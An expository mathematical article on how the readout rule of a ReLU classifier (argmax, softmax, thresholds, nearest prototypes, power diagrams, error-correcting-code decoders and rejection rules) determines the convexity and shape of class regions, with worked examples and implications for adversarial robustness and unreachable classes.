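# How the Readout Shapes Class Regions in ReLU Networks, and What This Means for Adversarial Robustness

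## ReLU networks, readouts and adversarial perturbations

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates between affine maps and the rectified linear unit (ReLU). An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The ReLU is the function max(0, t), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. To classify an input such as an image, the network computes a short list of numbers, usually one per class. A rule called the readout turns those numbers into a decision, usually by picking the class with the largest number.

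The network and readout together divide the input space into class regions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that moves an input across the border of its class region. The distance to the border depends on the region's shape. Some class regions are a single convex, flat-sided piece, while others are made up of many such pieces.

### Flat-sided sets and two ways to measure distance

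An input with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A hyperplane is the set of points x with a · x = b, for some nonzero vector a and number b. In the plane it is a line, and in three dimensions it is a flat sheet. A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, with or without the hyperplane itself. A polyhedron is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. It can be unbounded, like a quadrant of the plane.

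A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Half-spaces are convex because if a · x ≤ b holds at both ends of a segment, it holds at every weighted average of the ends. Intersections of convex sets are also convex, because if two points lie in every set, so does the segment between them. Every polyhedron is therefore convex, since it is an intersection of half-spaces. A union of convex sets may not be convex (two squares that meet only at a corner form a non-convex set), and much of the geometry of class regions depends on this difference between intersections and unions.

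Two norms measure the size of a perturbation δ. The l2 norm is its ordinary length, √(δ1² + … + δd²). The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. The perturbation (0.3, −0.4) has l2 norm 0.5 and l-infinity norm 0.4, but the gap between the norms can be much larger in high dimensions. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so a change of 0.1 to every pixel has l-infinity norm 0.1 and l2 norm 2.8. The perturbations up to a given size form a ball in l2 and a cube in l-infinity, so which of two borders is nearer can depend on the norm.

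### The layers, the logits and the readout

Up to notation, the layers look like this in Singla and Feizi (2019), *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*. Set a₀ = x. Each hidden layer k = 1, …, m − 1 computes

uₖ = Wₖ aₖ₋₁ + bₖ, then aₖ = max(0, uₖ) on every unit,

and the last layer computes z = Wₘ aₘ₋₁ + bₘ, with no max. The matrices Wₖ hold the weights and the vectors bₖ the offsets (many papers say "biases"). The K entries of z are the logits. A hidden unit is active at x if its entry of uₖ is positive. Vectors of logits live in output space, and the last hidden vectors aₘ₋₁ live in feature space. The format is less narrow than it looks: Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that convolutions, batch normalisation and average pooling all fit it with suitable weights and offsets.

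The argmax readout picks the class with the largest logit. Many classifiers first convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, but softmax preserves their order, so the argmax decision stays the same. "Readout" can also mean the last affine layer itself, as with the "affine readout" in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks and Continuous* (2026). Here, the readout is only the rule applied to the logits, and the readout weights are the matrix Wₘ used to compute them.

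*Intrinsic-Extrinsic Coupling in Learning Dynamics* (2026) resolves a tie for the largest logit in favor of the class with the lowest index, and treats this rule as part of the readout. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two or more classes tie for the largest logit. Lim and colleagues use a looser, pairwise definition, in which the boundary between classes i and j contains every input where those two logits are equal, even if a third class has a larger logit and the predicted class need not change there.

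### Why the network is affine once the active units are fixed

The function max(0, t) has a kink at zero, so the network as a whole is not affine. But the function is linear on either side of the kink, returning t when t is positive and 0 when t is negative. If we know which units are active, we can therefore replace every max in the network with t for the active units and 0 for the rest.

Take a set of inputs on which the same hidden units are active throughout; this is an activation region. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit of layer k and a 0 for each inactive one, so that aₖ = Dₖ uₖ on this set. We want effective weights Vₖ and effective offsets cₖ with uₖ = Vₖ x + cₖ. For the first layer, V₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁. Now suppose we have them for layer k. Then aₖ = Dₖ Vₖ x + Dₖ cₖ, and the next affine layer gives

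uₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ (Dₖ Vₖ x + Dₖ cₖ) + bₖ₊₁.

Collecting terms,

Vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ Dₖ Vₖ and cₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ Dₖ cₖ + bₖ₊₁.

Each active unit passes its weights and offset to the next layer, multiplied by the weight of the connection, while inactive units contribute nothing. The receiving unit then adds its own offset. Repeating this through the last layer gives z = Vₘ x + cₘ, an affine function of the input.

Singla and Feizi prove the same recursion. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, unroll it into one product and note that a forward pass through the network is enough to compute it. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, misstates the offsets in a version where inactive units pass theirs on unweighted and active units pass on none. For a single hidden unit max(0,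 x + 1) followed by a unit that doubles its output, the true value at x = 1 is 4, but the printed recursion gives 2. The error does not affect the step that uses the recursion, a division of input space into convex pieces, because the corrected functions are also affine on each piece.

The recursion also implies that each activation region is a convex polyhedron. Once the activation pattern of the earlier layers is fixed, a unit's input is an affine function of x, so requiring the unit to be active (or inactive) restricts x to a half-space. The activation region is the intersection of N such half-spaces, one for each hidden unit.

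Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, show how these polyhedra fit together in a network with two inputs, three units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The first three units divide the plane into 7 regions along three straight lines. The fourth unit switches on and off along a line that is straight inside each region but bends wherever it crosses into the next. In their drawing, this line forms a closed loop through 6 of the 7 regions and splits each in two, which makes 13 regions. Four units have 2⁴ = 16 possible on/off patterns, so three never occur. Missing patterns are normal. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives 2ⁿ as the upper limit for a layer of n units and notes that many of the combinations are infeasible in practice.

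Gaines and Bi also prove that, for almost all choices of weights, the regions have on average at most 2d faces, whatever the width and depth of the network. For an MNIST classifier, that is an average of at most 1,568 faces per region, even with a hundred thousand hidden units. Large networks are therefore difficult less because of any single region than because the number of regions can grow exponentially.

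### A network with three classes

A very small network shows all the parts at work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units,

h1 = max(0, x1) and h2 = max(0, x2).

Its three classes A, B and C have the logits

zA = 1, zB = h1 + h2, zC = 2·h1 − 1.

The hidden units switch on and off along the two coordinate axes, so the activation regions are the four quadrants of the plane.

| Activation region | Active units | zA | zB | zC |
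|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | h1 and h2 | 1 | x1 + x2 | 2·x1 − 1 |
| x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0 | h1 | 1 | x1 | 2·x1 − 1 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0 | h2 | 1 | x2 | −1 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | none | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The second row can be used to check the recursion. The weights from (h1, h2) to the logits are (0, 0) for A, (1, 1) for B and (2, 0) for C, with offsets 1, 0 and −1. Setting the weights from the inactive h2 to zero leaves (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The offsets don't change because the hidden units have no offsets of their own.

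The argmax readout picks the class with the largest logit. Inside one activation region, the difference between two logits is affine, so two classes tie along a straight line. In the quadrant where both units are active, B's logit exceeds A's where x1 + x2 > 1 and exceeds C's where x2 > x1 − 1. The readout picks B where both conditions hold, A in the triangle next to the origin, and C below the line x2 = x1 − 1. Where only h1 is active, it picks A up to x1 = 1 and C beyond. Where only h2 is active, it picks A up to x2 = 1 and B beyond. Where neither unit is active, it picks A.

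Croce and colleagues state that, within an activation region, the part argmax assigns to one of K classes is the intersection of that region with K − 1 further half-spaces, one for each rival class. Each part is therefore a polyhedron. The class region is the union of these polyhedra over all activation regions, so it can be non-convex, as B's region is. An appendix to *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the border between classes as flat pieces joined along lower-dimensional faces. It attributes the difficulty of verification to the number of regions that matter and the way their boundary pieces meet.

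The tie convention matters even in this network. All three logits equal 1 along the ray x1 = 1, x2 ≤ 0. If ties go to the class first in the alphabet, the ray belongs to A. If ties went to B instead, B's region would gain a zero-width spike extending far from any input where B has the strictly largest logit. The looser pairwise boundary also includes points where the decision doesn't change. At (1, 2), for example, the logits of A and C are both 1, but B's is 3, so all nearby inputs are also classified as B.

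### Adversarial perturbations and the robust radius

Kůrková recounts that Szegedy and colleagues started the study of imperceptible changes that make a network misclassify test images, and called the altered images "adversarial". The robust radius measures how vulnerable an input is to such changes. It is the distance, in a chosen norm, to the nearest input that gets another class. If points on the boundary still count for the old class, no nearest input exists, and the radius is the infimum of the distances to inputs that get another class. Croce and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a tie as a change of class. They also allow constraints, such as requiring every pixel of the altered image to stay between 0 and 1.

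At the input (0.5, 0.4), the example network has logits 1, 0.9 and 0, so argmax picks A. The margin, which is the logit of the chosen class minus the largest other logit, is 0.1. Adding 0.1 to both coordinates changes the logits to 1, 1.1 and 0.2, so argmax picks B. The robust radius is therefore at most 0.1 in the l-infinity norm and at most about 0.14 in the l2 norm. Doubling every logit would double the margin without moving any border between classes, so the margin is not a distance.

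A successful attack finds one perturbation that changes the class, which gives only an upper bound on the robust radius. A guarantee requires a certificate, a proven lower bound below which no perturbation changes the class. Singla and Feizi stress this distinction because many defences withstood the attacks of their day but failed against later ones.

Croce and colleagues write that for networks with ordinary training, the smallest successful perturbation is very small at almost any input from the data. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also reports boundaries close to natural inputs, within large subspaces, across architectures and datasets, although it leaves large-scale analysis of non-smooth activations such as ReLU to future work. Why the boundaries lie so close is less clear. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* attributes this to training with a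 fixed architecture, and proves that training ReLU classifiers this way yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence* (2026) finds that high input dimension is a fundamental factor, but leaves open whether the phenomenon comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry and data or from the architecture of deep networks.

One can replace the readout without changing the layers before it. At the input (2, 0.5), the example network has logits 1, 2.5 and 3, and argmax picks C. A readout that accepts every class with a logit above 2 accepts both B and C at the same point. Changing the readout does not change the four quadrants or the affine logits on each. The hidden layers determine the activation regions, and the readout divides them into pieces and assigns the pieces to classes. How much does the readout determine the shape of a class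 region and the distance to its border?

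## How different readouts divide the output space

A readout's decision depends only on the logits, so the readout divides the output space into fixed sets, one per decision. A class region consists of the inputs whose logits fall into the set for that class. These sets depend only on the decision rule, so one can work them out without knowing the network's weights. Below, K is the number of classes and N is the number of logits. Argmax requires N = K, but prototype and code readouts also allow N to differ from K.

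### Argmax and softmax

Ties aside, argmax assigns a logit vector z to class i if zᵢ ≥ zⱼ for every other class j. Each of these K − 1 inequalities defines a half-space bounded by the hyperplane zᵢ = zⱼ, so the region for class i is an intersection of K − 1 half-spaces, which is a convex polyhedron. All K − 1 inequalities are needed, because if zⱼ is larger than zᵢ and every other logit is smaller than zᵢ, only the inequality for j fails.

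All the hyperplanes pass through the origin, so multiplying z by a positive number never changes the class, which means each class region is a cone. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the class either, because the differences between logits stay the same. With three classes, the regions look like three equal 120-degree sectors when viewed along the direction (1, 1, 1).

In output space, the l2 distance from the logit vector z to the hyperplane zᵢ = zⱼ is (zᵢ − zⱼ)/√2, so the distance to the nearest tie is the margin divided by √2. In the l-infinity norm, it is half the margin, because lowering the largest logit and raising the runner-up by half the gap each makes them equal. The example network had logits 1, 0.9 and 0 at the input (0.5, 0.4), so the nearest tie is 0.07 away in l2 and 0.05 away in l-infinity. These distances are between logit vectors, and the robust radius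 also depends on how quickly the logits change with the input.

Softmax turns the logits into the probabilities

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it leaves the cones unchanged. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) call softmax "essentially a convexity-inducing device" in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, but their proof removes the softmax in its first step and relies on the last layer. At a weighted average of two feature vectors, each logit is the same weighted average of its values at those vectors. If class i has the largest logit at both vectors, it therefore has the largest logit everywhere between them. They write the last layer without offsets, but the argument also works with offsets because the weights of the average add up to 1.

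The last layer maps straight segments to straight segments, so the feature vectors it maps into a convex set of logit vectors also form a convex set. A half-space of logit vectors corresponds to a half-space of feature vectors (or, in degenerate cases, to all of them or none). The convexity results below therefore hold in both spaces.

### One threshold or several

A network with a single output classifies by applying a threshold instead of comparing outputs. Kůrková studies networks that end in a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 or 0 depending on the sign of v · y + b, where y is the last hidden vector. The two classes are the two halves of a line in output space and the half-spaces on either side of a hyperplane in feature space. By her convention, the hyperplane itself belongs to the side where v · y + b ≤ 0, so one half-space is closed and the other open. Argmax with two classes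 is equivalent to a threshold at zero on z₁ − z₂, because z₁ ≥ z₂ exactly when z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0.

A readout that applies a separate threshold to each of K logits returns a set of labels instead of one class. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that decides separately whether an image shows indoors or outdoors, night or day, sun or rain. Each logit t passes through the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and the label applies if the result is above 0.5, which happens exactly when t is positive. K yes-or-no decisions allow 2ᴷ label sets.

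A multi-label readout compares each logit with a fixed threshold. When the threshold is zero, a label set fixes the sign of all K logits, so it occupies one orthant, the K-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant. An orthant is the intersection of K half-spaces, one for each logit. An argmax cone needs only K − 1, because argmax compares the largest logit with each of the others. A nonzero threshold moves the orthants' common corner away from the origin without changing their shape.

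Merging label sets into one decision can destroy convexity, depending on which sets are merged. If the decision is whether label 1 is present, the answer is yes on half of the orthants, which together form the convex half-space z₁ > 0. If the decision is whether at least one of labels 1 and 2 is present, the answer is yes at (1, −3) and (−3, 1) but no at their midpoint (−1, −1), so the yes region is not convex.

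### Nearest prototypes and power diagrams

A prototype readout stores one vector pᵢ for each class and picks the class whose prototype is nearest to z. To find the shape of its classes, expand the squared l2 distance:

‖z − pᵢ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 pᵢ · z + ‖pᵢ‖².

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every prototype and drops out of the comparison. The nearest prototype is therefore the one with the largest value of

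pᵢ · z − ‖pᵢ‖²/2,

which is an affine function of z. The readout amounts to one more affine layer followed by argmax, and each class is an intersection of at most K − 1 half-spaces. The border between two classes is the hyperplane halfway between their prototypes, at right angles to the line that joins them. The supplement to the published version of *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* uses the same expansion to prove that the classes are convex. (Its definition of a class, as printed, compares the distance to pᵢ with itself, but the proof has the correct comparison with pⱼ.)

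Picking the nearest one-hot vector is the same as taking the argmax. The one-hot vector pᵢ of class i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so pᵢ · z is zᵢ. These vectors all have norm 1, so the term ‖pᵢ‖²/2 is the same for every class. At the logits (1, 2.5, 3), the squared distances to the three one-hot vectors are 15.25, 12.25 and 11.25, and both rules pick the third class.

In the prototype readout, the weights pᵢ determine the offsets −‖pᵢ‖²/2. If the offsets can take any value, the result is a more general division called a power diagram. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) give each cell a centroid μₖ and a number rₖ, which they call the "radius". A point z belongs to the cell with the smallest value of ‖z − μₖ‖² − rₖ. If all the rₖ are equal, this is the nearest-prototype division, also known as a Voronoi diagram.

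Their theorem states that choosing the largest of the affine functions aₖ · z + bₖ produces a power diagram with

μₖ = aₖ and rₖ = 2bₖ + ‖aₖ‖².

Substituting these values into the definition gives

‖z − aₖ‖² − 2bₖ − ‖aₖ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2(aₖ · z + bₖ),

so the smallest value on the left belongs to the largest affine function on the right. Balestriero and colleagues apply the theorem to hidden units, since a ReLU is the larger of zero and an affine function. The algebra works equally well for an argmax over logits. It also runs backwards, so every power diagram is the argmax of some affine functions.

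Raising one offset moves the borders of its cell outward, parallel to themselves, so the cell grows and its neighbours shrink. If the borders move far enough, a centre can lie outside its own cell. On a line, for example, the functions 0 and z − 5 have centres 0 and 1, but the border between their cells is at 5, so both centres lie in the first cell. A cell can also be empty. Neither happens with distinct prototypes, because each prototype is nearest to itself.

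Free offsets also allow divisions that are impossible with one prototype per class and no offsets. For example, suppose five classes on a line have borders at 0, 1, 10 and 11. Without offsets, each border must lie midway between the prototypes on either side. The second prototype lies between 0 and 1, so the third must lie between 1 and 2. The fourth must then lie between 18 and 19, but its class ends at 11. A power diagram can produce these borders because its offsets can shift each border away from the midpoint.

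The cancellation of ‖z‖² is specific to the l2 distance, and class regions under other distances may not be convex. For example, suppose the readout uses the l1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, and has prototypes (0, 0) and (2, 1). The points (0.4, 2) and (0.9, 0.5) are both nearer to the first prototype, at 2.4 against 2.6 and 1.4 against 1.6. Their midpoint (0.65, 1.25) is nearer to the second, at 1.6 against 1.9, so the first prototype's region is not convex. Even with the l2 distance, a class's region is guaranteed to be convex only if the class has a single prototype. If class A has prototypes at −1 and 1 on a line and class B has one at 0, A's region has two separate parts.

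Some readouts compare directions instead of distances. The cosine similarity between z and pᵢ is

z · pᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖pᵢ‖).

Cosine similarity divides every class's score by the same positive factor ‖z‖, so the readout picks the class whose rescaled prototype pᵢ/‖pᵢ‖ has the largest inner product with z. These inner products have no offsets, so each class region is a convex cone, formed by intersecting at most K − 1 half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin. The similarity is undefined at the origin. Comparing directions instead of distances can change the decision. With prototypes (1, 0) and (3, 3), the point (1, 0.9) is much nearer to the first prototype, but its direction is almost exactly that of the second.

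Cones are never bounded, but a cell in a Voronoi or power diagram can be. Bounding a cell in N dimensions takes at least N + 1 half-spaces, because with fewer the cell extends forever in some direction. Each other class contributes one half-space, so a bounded cell requires at least N + 2 classes. With one logit per class, the number of classes K equals N, so every class region is unbounded.

### Why convex classes have flat borders

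If a readout assigns each point of output space to exactly one of K classes, and every class is convex, then the borders between classes are flat and each class is an intersection of at most K − 1 half-spaces.

A hyperplane can separate any two disjoint convex sets. For class i, choose one such hyperplane for each of the other K − 1 classes, and let Pᵢ be the intersection of the closed half-spaces that contain class i. Then Pᵢ contains all of class i, and no other class contains an interior point of Pᵢ, because each lies on the other side of one of the hyperplanes. Since every point belongs to some class, the interior of Pᵢ belongs to class i. Class i is therefore the polyhedron Pᵢ, except perhaps for some points on its faces.

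So if any border between classes is curved, at least one class is non-convex. The result also covers readouts that can refuse to decide, as long as "rejected" counts as another class.

### Codewords and Hamming decoding

Error-correcting output codes replace the one-hot vectors with longer strings of bits. Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, give each class a codeword and train one binary function for each bit. To classify an input, they compute its bits and choose the class whose codeword is nearest in Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings differ. In a six-bit code for handwritten digits, each bit stands for a feature such as a vertical line or a closed curve. If the network's output is 110001, the nearest codeword is 110000, so the input is classified as a 4.

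Let d be the smallest Hamming distance between any two codewords. The code corrects up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down, because the output is then still nearer to the right codeword than to any other. Dietterich and Bakiri also give a 15-bit code for the ten digits with d = 7, which corrects up to three wrong bits. Any two one-hot codewords differ in only two positions, so a one-hot code can't correct even one wrong bit.

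In a ReLU network, the bits are the signs of the N logits, with codewords made of + and −. Hamming decoding ignores the size of the logits, so it assigns each whole orthant to one class. The 15-bit code divides the output space into 32,768 orthants. Each class receives at least 576 of them: its codeword's orthant and those that differ from it in one, two or three signs. Across all classes, these account for 5,760 orthants. The other 27,008 differ from every codeword in at least four signs and go to the class with the nearest codeword, with a tie rule where necessary.

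The smallest example has three logits and two classes with codewords +++ and −−−. Hamming decoding picks +++ if at least two logits are positive. The vectors (3, 1, −9) and (−9, 1, 3) both have two positive logits, so both belong to +++. Their midpoint (−3, 1, −3) has only one, so it belongs to −−−. The set for +++, which consists of four orthants, is therefore not convex. Swapping the signs shows the same for −−−.

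Every code that corrects at least one wrong bit has this property. Let A and B be two classes whose codewords, written as vectors of +1s and −1s, differ in m positions. For each of these positions, take A's codeword and replace the entry there with one of opposite sign and size 2m − 1. This produces m vectors, each with a single wrong bit, so Hamming decoding assigns them all to A. Now average them. In each of the m positions, m − 1 vectors have A's value and one has the opposite sign and size 2m − 1, so the average is

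((m − 1) − (2m − 1))/m = −1

times A's value. Elsewhere the average equals A's value. The average is therefore exactly B's codeword, which belongs to B. With the codewords +++ and −−−, the three vectors are (−5, 1, 1), (1, −5, 1) and (1, 1, −5), and their average is (−1, −1, −1). Under Hamming decoding, a class cannot both tolerate a wrong bit in any position and be convex.

Hamming decoding with one-hot codewords cannot correct any wrong bits, and it also differs from argmax. For example, the logits (1, 2.5, 3) are all positive, so the bits are 111, which is two bits away from each of the codewords 100, 010 and 001. Hamming decoding therefore gives a three-way tie, whereas argmax chooses the third class. Hamming decoding selects a single class only where exactly one logit is positive. Dietterich and Bakiri describe the standard one-per-class method as choosing the highest output, which avoids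 these ties.

### Soft decoding

Hamming decoding makes a network hard to test with gradient-based attacks, because small changes to the logits within an orthant don't change the decision and so provide no gradient to follow. For this reason, *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) replaces it with a soft decoder that uses the size of the logits as well as their signs.

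The simplest soft decoder picks the codeword with the largest inner product with z. This is an argmax of linear functions, so each class region is a convex cone formed by intersecting at most K − 1 half-spaces. Codewords made of +1s and −1s all have norm √N, so the chosen codeword also has the smallest l2 distance to z and the highest cosine similarity with it. If the codewords are +++ and −−−, the decoder picks +++ when the sum of the three logits is positive. One logit of large magnitude can therefore outweigh two smaller ones, as −9 does in (3, 1, −9).

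Philippon and Gagné first pass each logit through tanh, a function that rises from −1 to 1, is close to t for small t and levels off for large t. They then pick the class with the largest value of

hₖ = cₖ₁ tanh(z₁) + … + cₖ_N tanh(z_N),

where cₖ is the codeword of class k. The three decoders give different answers for the codewords +++ and −−−:

| Logits | Hamming decoding | Sum of the logits | Sum after tanh |
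|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, −9) | +++ | −5, so −−− | 0.76, so +++ |
| (−9, 1, 3) | +++ | −5, so −−− | 0.76, so +++ |
| (−3, 1, −3) | −−− | −5, so −−− | −1.23, so −−− |
| (1, 1, −3) | +++ | −1, so −−− | 0.53, so +++ |
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.3) | +++ | −0.1, so −−− | −0.09, so −−− |

The first three rows show that the tanh decoder has non-convex classes too. The last two rows show that its classes are not cones, since dividing every logit by 10 changes the decision. The decoder behaves like the plain inner product near the origin, where tanh(t) is almost t, and like Hamming decoding far from the origin, where tanh(t) is almost the sign of t. In between, the border bends from one shape towards the other.

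Whether a border is curved depends on how many positions the two codewords differ in. If they differ in two positions, numbered 1 and 2 here, the other terms cancel and the border is where tanh(z₁) = tanh(z₂) or tanh(z₁) = −tanh(z₂). Since tanh is increasing and odd, these equations reduce to z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂, which are both flat. If the codewords differ in three or more positions, the equation does not simplify this way and the border is curved. The averaging argument for Hamming decoding also applies here, with all the vectors multiplied by a large number so that tanh is close to ±1. If the codewords all differ from one another in at least three positions, every class of the tanh decoder is non-convex.

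Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), also compute probabilities from the decoder. They transform the logits, using tanh for codewords of ±1 and the logistic function for codewords of 0 and 1. They then take the inner product of each codeword with the transformed logits, set negative results to zero and divide by the total. This formula is undefined when no inner product is positive. For the two codewords (+, +) and (+, −), both inner products are negative wherever z₁ < −|z₂|, so the formula divides zero by zero on this quarter of the plane. The rule of Philippon and Gagné still picks a class there, because it only takes the larger of the two values.

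Verma and Swami recommend Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half of their positions. For ten classes and 16 bits, the distance is 8, which is the maximum for a code of this size according to a bound they quote. The class regions of such a code are very wide in some directions. They plot an example with 32 classes and 32 logits, in which they set 29 logits to ±3 to match one class's codeword and vary the other three. Whatever values those three take, the inner product with the matching codeword stays above 25 and the inner product with any other codeword stays below 6, so the decision is the same on the whole three-dimensional slice. Under argmax, by contrast, raising a single rival logit far enough always changes the class.

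Soft decoding can also change the probabilities without moving any borders. With one-hot codewords and the logistic function, the largest logit still wins, so the classes are the argmax cones. But at the logits (8, 4), softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.98, while the logistic decoder gives it only 0.50. Verma and Swami see this difference as the main advantage. Softmax gives uncertain probabilities only in a thin layer around the hyperplane where two logits are equal, while their decoder does so over a large volume. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, repeat this explanation, although their attacks defeat most such networks. Both they and Tondi and colleagues also write that the formula reduces to softmax for one-hot codewords. This is true only if softmax replaces the logistic function,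 as Verma and Swami specify.

The logistic decoder's extra uncertainty lies where both logits are positive, so the volume of uncertainty is smaller than Verma and Swami's explanation suggests. They argue that an attacker who wants a confident error must lower one logit and raise another at the same time, but lowering one can be enough. When t is strongly negative, the logistic function is almost equal to exp(t), so the decoder gives nearly the same probabilities as softmax where both logits are strongly negative. For example, if an attacker starts at (4, −4) and lowers the first logit to −8 without changing the second, both the logistic decoder and softmax give the second class a probability of 0.98.

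### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A readout can also refuse to decide. A common rule accepts class i only if its softmax probability is at least some limit t, such as 0.9. Although softmax involves exponentials, the accepted set is convex. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(zᵢ) turns the condition pᵢ ≥ t into

Σ exp(zⱼ − zᵢ) ≤ 1/t − 1,

where the sum runs over all classes j other than i. Suppose two logit vectors satisfy this. The exponential curve bends upwards, so its value at a weighted average of two numbers is at most the same weighted average of its values. This holds for every term, so it holds for the sum. At any point of the segment between the two vectors, the left side is then at most a weighted average of two numbers that are both at most 1/t − 1. The segment therefore stays in the accepted set.

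With two classes, the sum has only one term, and the accepted set is the half-space zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ log(t/(1 − t)). With three or more, the border is curved, so the set is no longer a polyhedron, but it contains one polyhedron and lies inside another. Class i must lead every rival by at least log(t/(1 − t)) to be accepted, and a lead of at least log((K − 1)t/(1 − t)) over every rival is sufficient. For ten classes and t = 0.9, these leads are about 2.2 and 4.4. A readout that thresholds the margin instead of the probability accepts exactly a polyhedron, the intersection of K − 1 half-spaces, which is the argmax cone shifted inward.

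Unlike the accepted sets, the rejected set is not always convex. With two classes and t above 0.5, it is a strip around the line z₁ = z₂, which is convex. With three classes and t = 0.9, the readout rejects (0, 0, −10), where the first two classes tie, and (0, −10, 0), where the first and third tie. But it accepts their midpoint (0, −5, −5), where the first class has a probability of 0.987. The rejected set is never convex with three or more classes and t above 0.5, because the accepted sets are convex and have curved borders, so the set on the other side of those borders cannot also be convex.

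Prototype readouts can reject points that are too far from every prototype. With an l2 distance limit of r, the accepted set for a class is the part of its cell inside a ball of radius r around the prototype. If all prototypes are more than 2r apart, the accepted set is the whole ball. A ball is convex by the triangle inequality, but in two or more dimensions it is not a polyhedron, because its surface is curved. It is also bounded, so the readout rejects very large logits, whereas argmax can assign them to a class as securely as any others. An l-infinity limit would give a cube, which is the intersection of 2N half-spaces. A lower limit on cosine similarity gives a round cone, which is unbounded, and is convex if the limit is zero or more.

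For codes, a natural rule is to reject a string of bits that is too far from every codeword. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) notes that earlier work on codes as a defence discussed error correction but did not use it in classifying, and aims to combine correction with rejection. If the readout accepts only exact codewords, each class is a single orthant and therefore convex. Once it also accepts strings with one wrong bit, the averaging argument applies and every class becomes non-convex.

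The table lists the shape of the set of points assigned to a single class. For separate thresholds, these are the points assigned a single label set, and for the two rejection rules, they are the accepted points.

| Readout | Convex? | Half-spaces | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax, with or without softmax | Yes | K − 1 | No |
| Threshold on one output | Yes | 1 | No |
| K separate thresholds | Yes | K | No |
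| Nearest prototype in l2, or any power diagram | Yes | At most K − 1 | Possible only if K ≥ N + 2 |
| Cosine similarity | Yes | At most K − 1 | No |
| Hamming decoding, at least one error corrected | No | N for each orthant in the union | No |
| Inner product with raw logits | Yes | At most K − 1 | No |
| Inner product after tanh, codewords at least 3 bits apart | No | None, curved border | No |
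| Softmax probability at least t | Yes | 1 if K = 2, otherwise curved border | No |
| Nearest prototype within l2 distance r | Yes | Curved border if N ≥ 2 | Yes |

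## Classes that a readout can never select

Argmax assigns each class a cone of logit vectors in output space, but the network may be unable to produce any vector in a given class's cone. If the last hidden layer has D units, the logits are an affine function of D features, so they lie in a flat subset of at most D dimensions. This subset can miss some of the K classes' cones entirely. In feature space, the half-spaces that define a missed class have no point in common.

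*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) calls such a class "unargmaxable"; we can more plainly call it unreachable. A class is reachable only if some feature vector makes its logit strictly larger than all the others. *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks* (Grivas, 2024) points out that if ties counted, no class would be unreachable in a network without offsets, because all the logits tie at the zero feature vector.

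### The convex-hull condition

Let h be the feature vector, wᵢ the weight vector of class i (row i of the readout weights) and bᵢ its offset, so that zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ. The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Suppose all the offsets are zero. If a class's weight vector lies in the convex hull of the others, its logit is always a weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them and the readout never selects the class. Grivas and colleagues credit this observation to Demeter and colleagues (2020). The converse also holds. If the weight vector lies outside the hull, some hyperplane separates it from the hull, and the readout selects the class at a feature vector perpendicular to that hyperplane.

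For example, take four classes and two features, with weight vectors (2, 0), (−1, 2), (−1, −2) and (0, 0). The logits are

z₁ = 2h₁, z₂ = −h₁ + 2h₂, z₃ = −h₁ − 2h₂, z₄ = 0.

The first three always add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more, and class 4 never wins outright.

In the same example, each of the six pairs of classes ties along a line through the origin. The six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors, each with a different ranking of the classes, so only 12 of the 24 rankings of four classes occur. Since z₄ is the average of the other three logits, class 4 never comes first or last, which rules out the six rankings that put it first and the six that put it last.

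Grivas and colleagues explain that, special cases aside, a readout with four classes, two features and no offsets can produce only 12 of the 24 possible class rankings, and the weights determine which 12. If the four weight vectors are the corners of an irregular convex quadrilateral, every class comes first in at least one of these rankings. Having too few features therefore always makes some rankings unreachable, but it does not necessarily prevent any class from ranking first.

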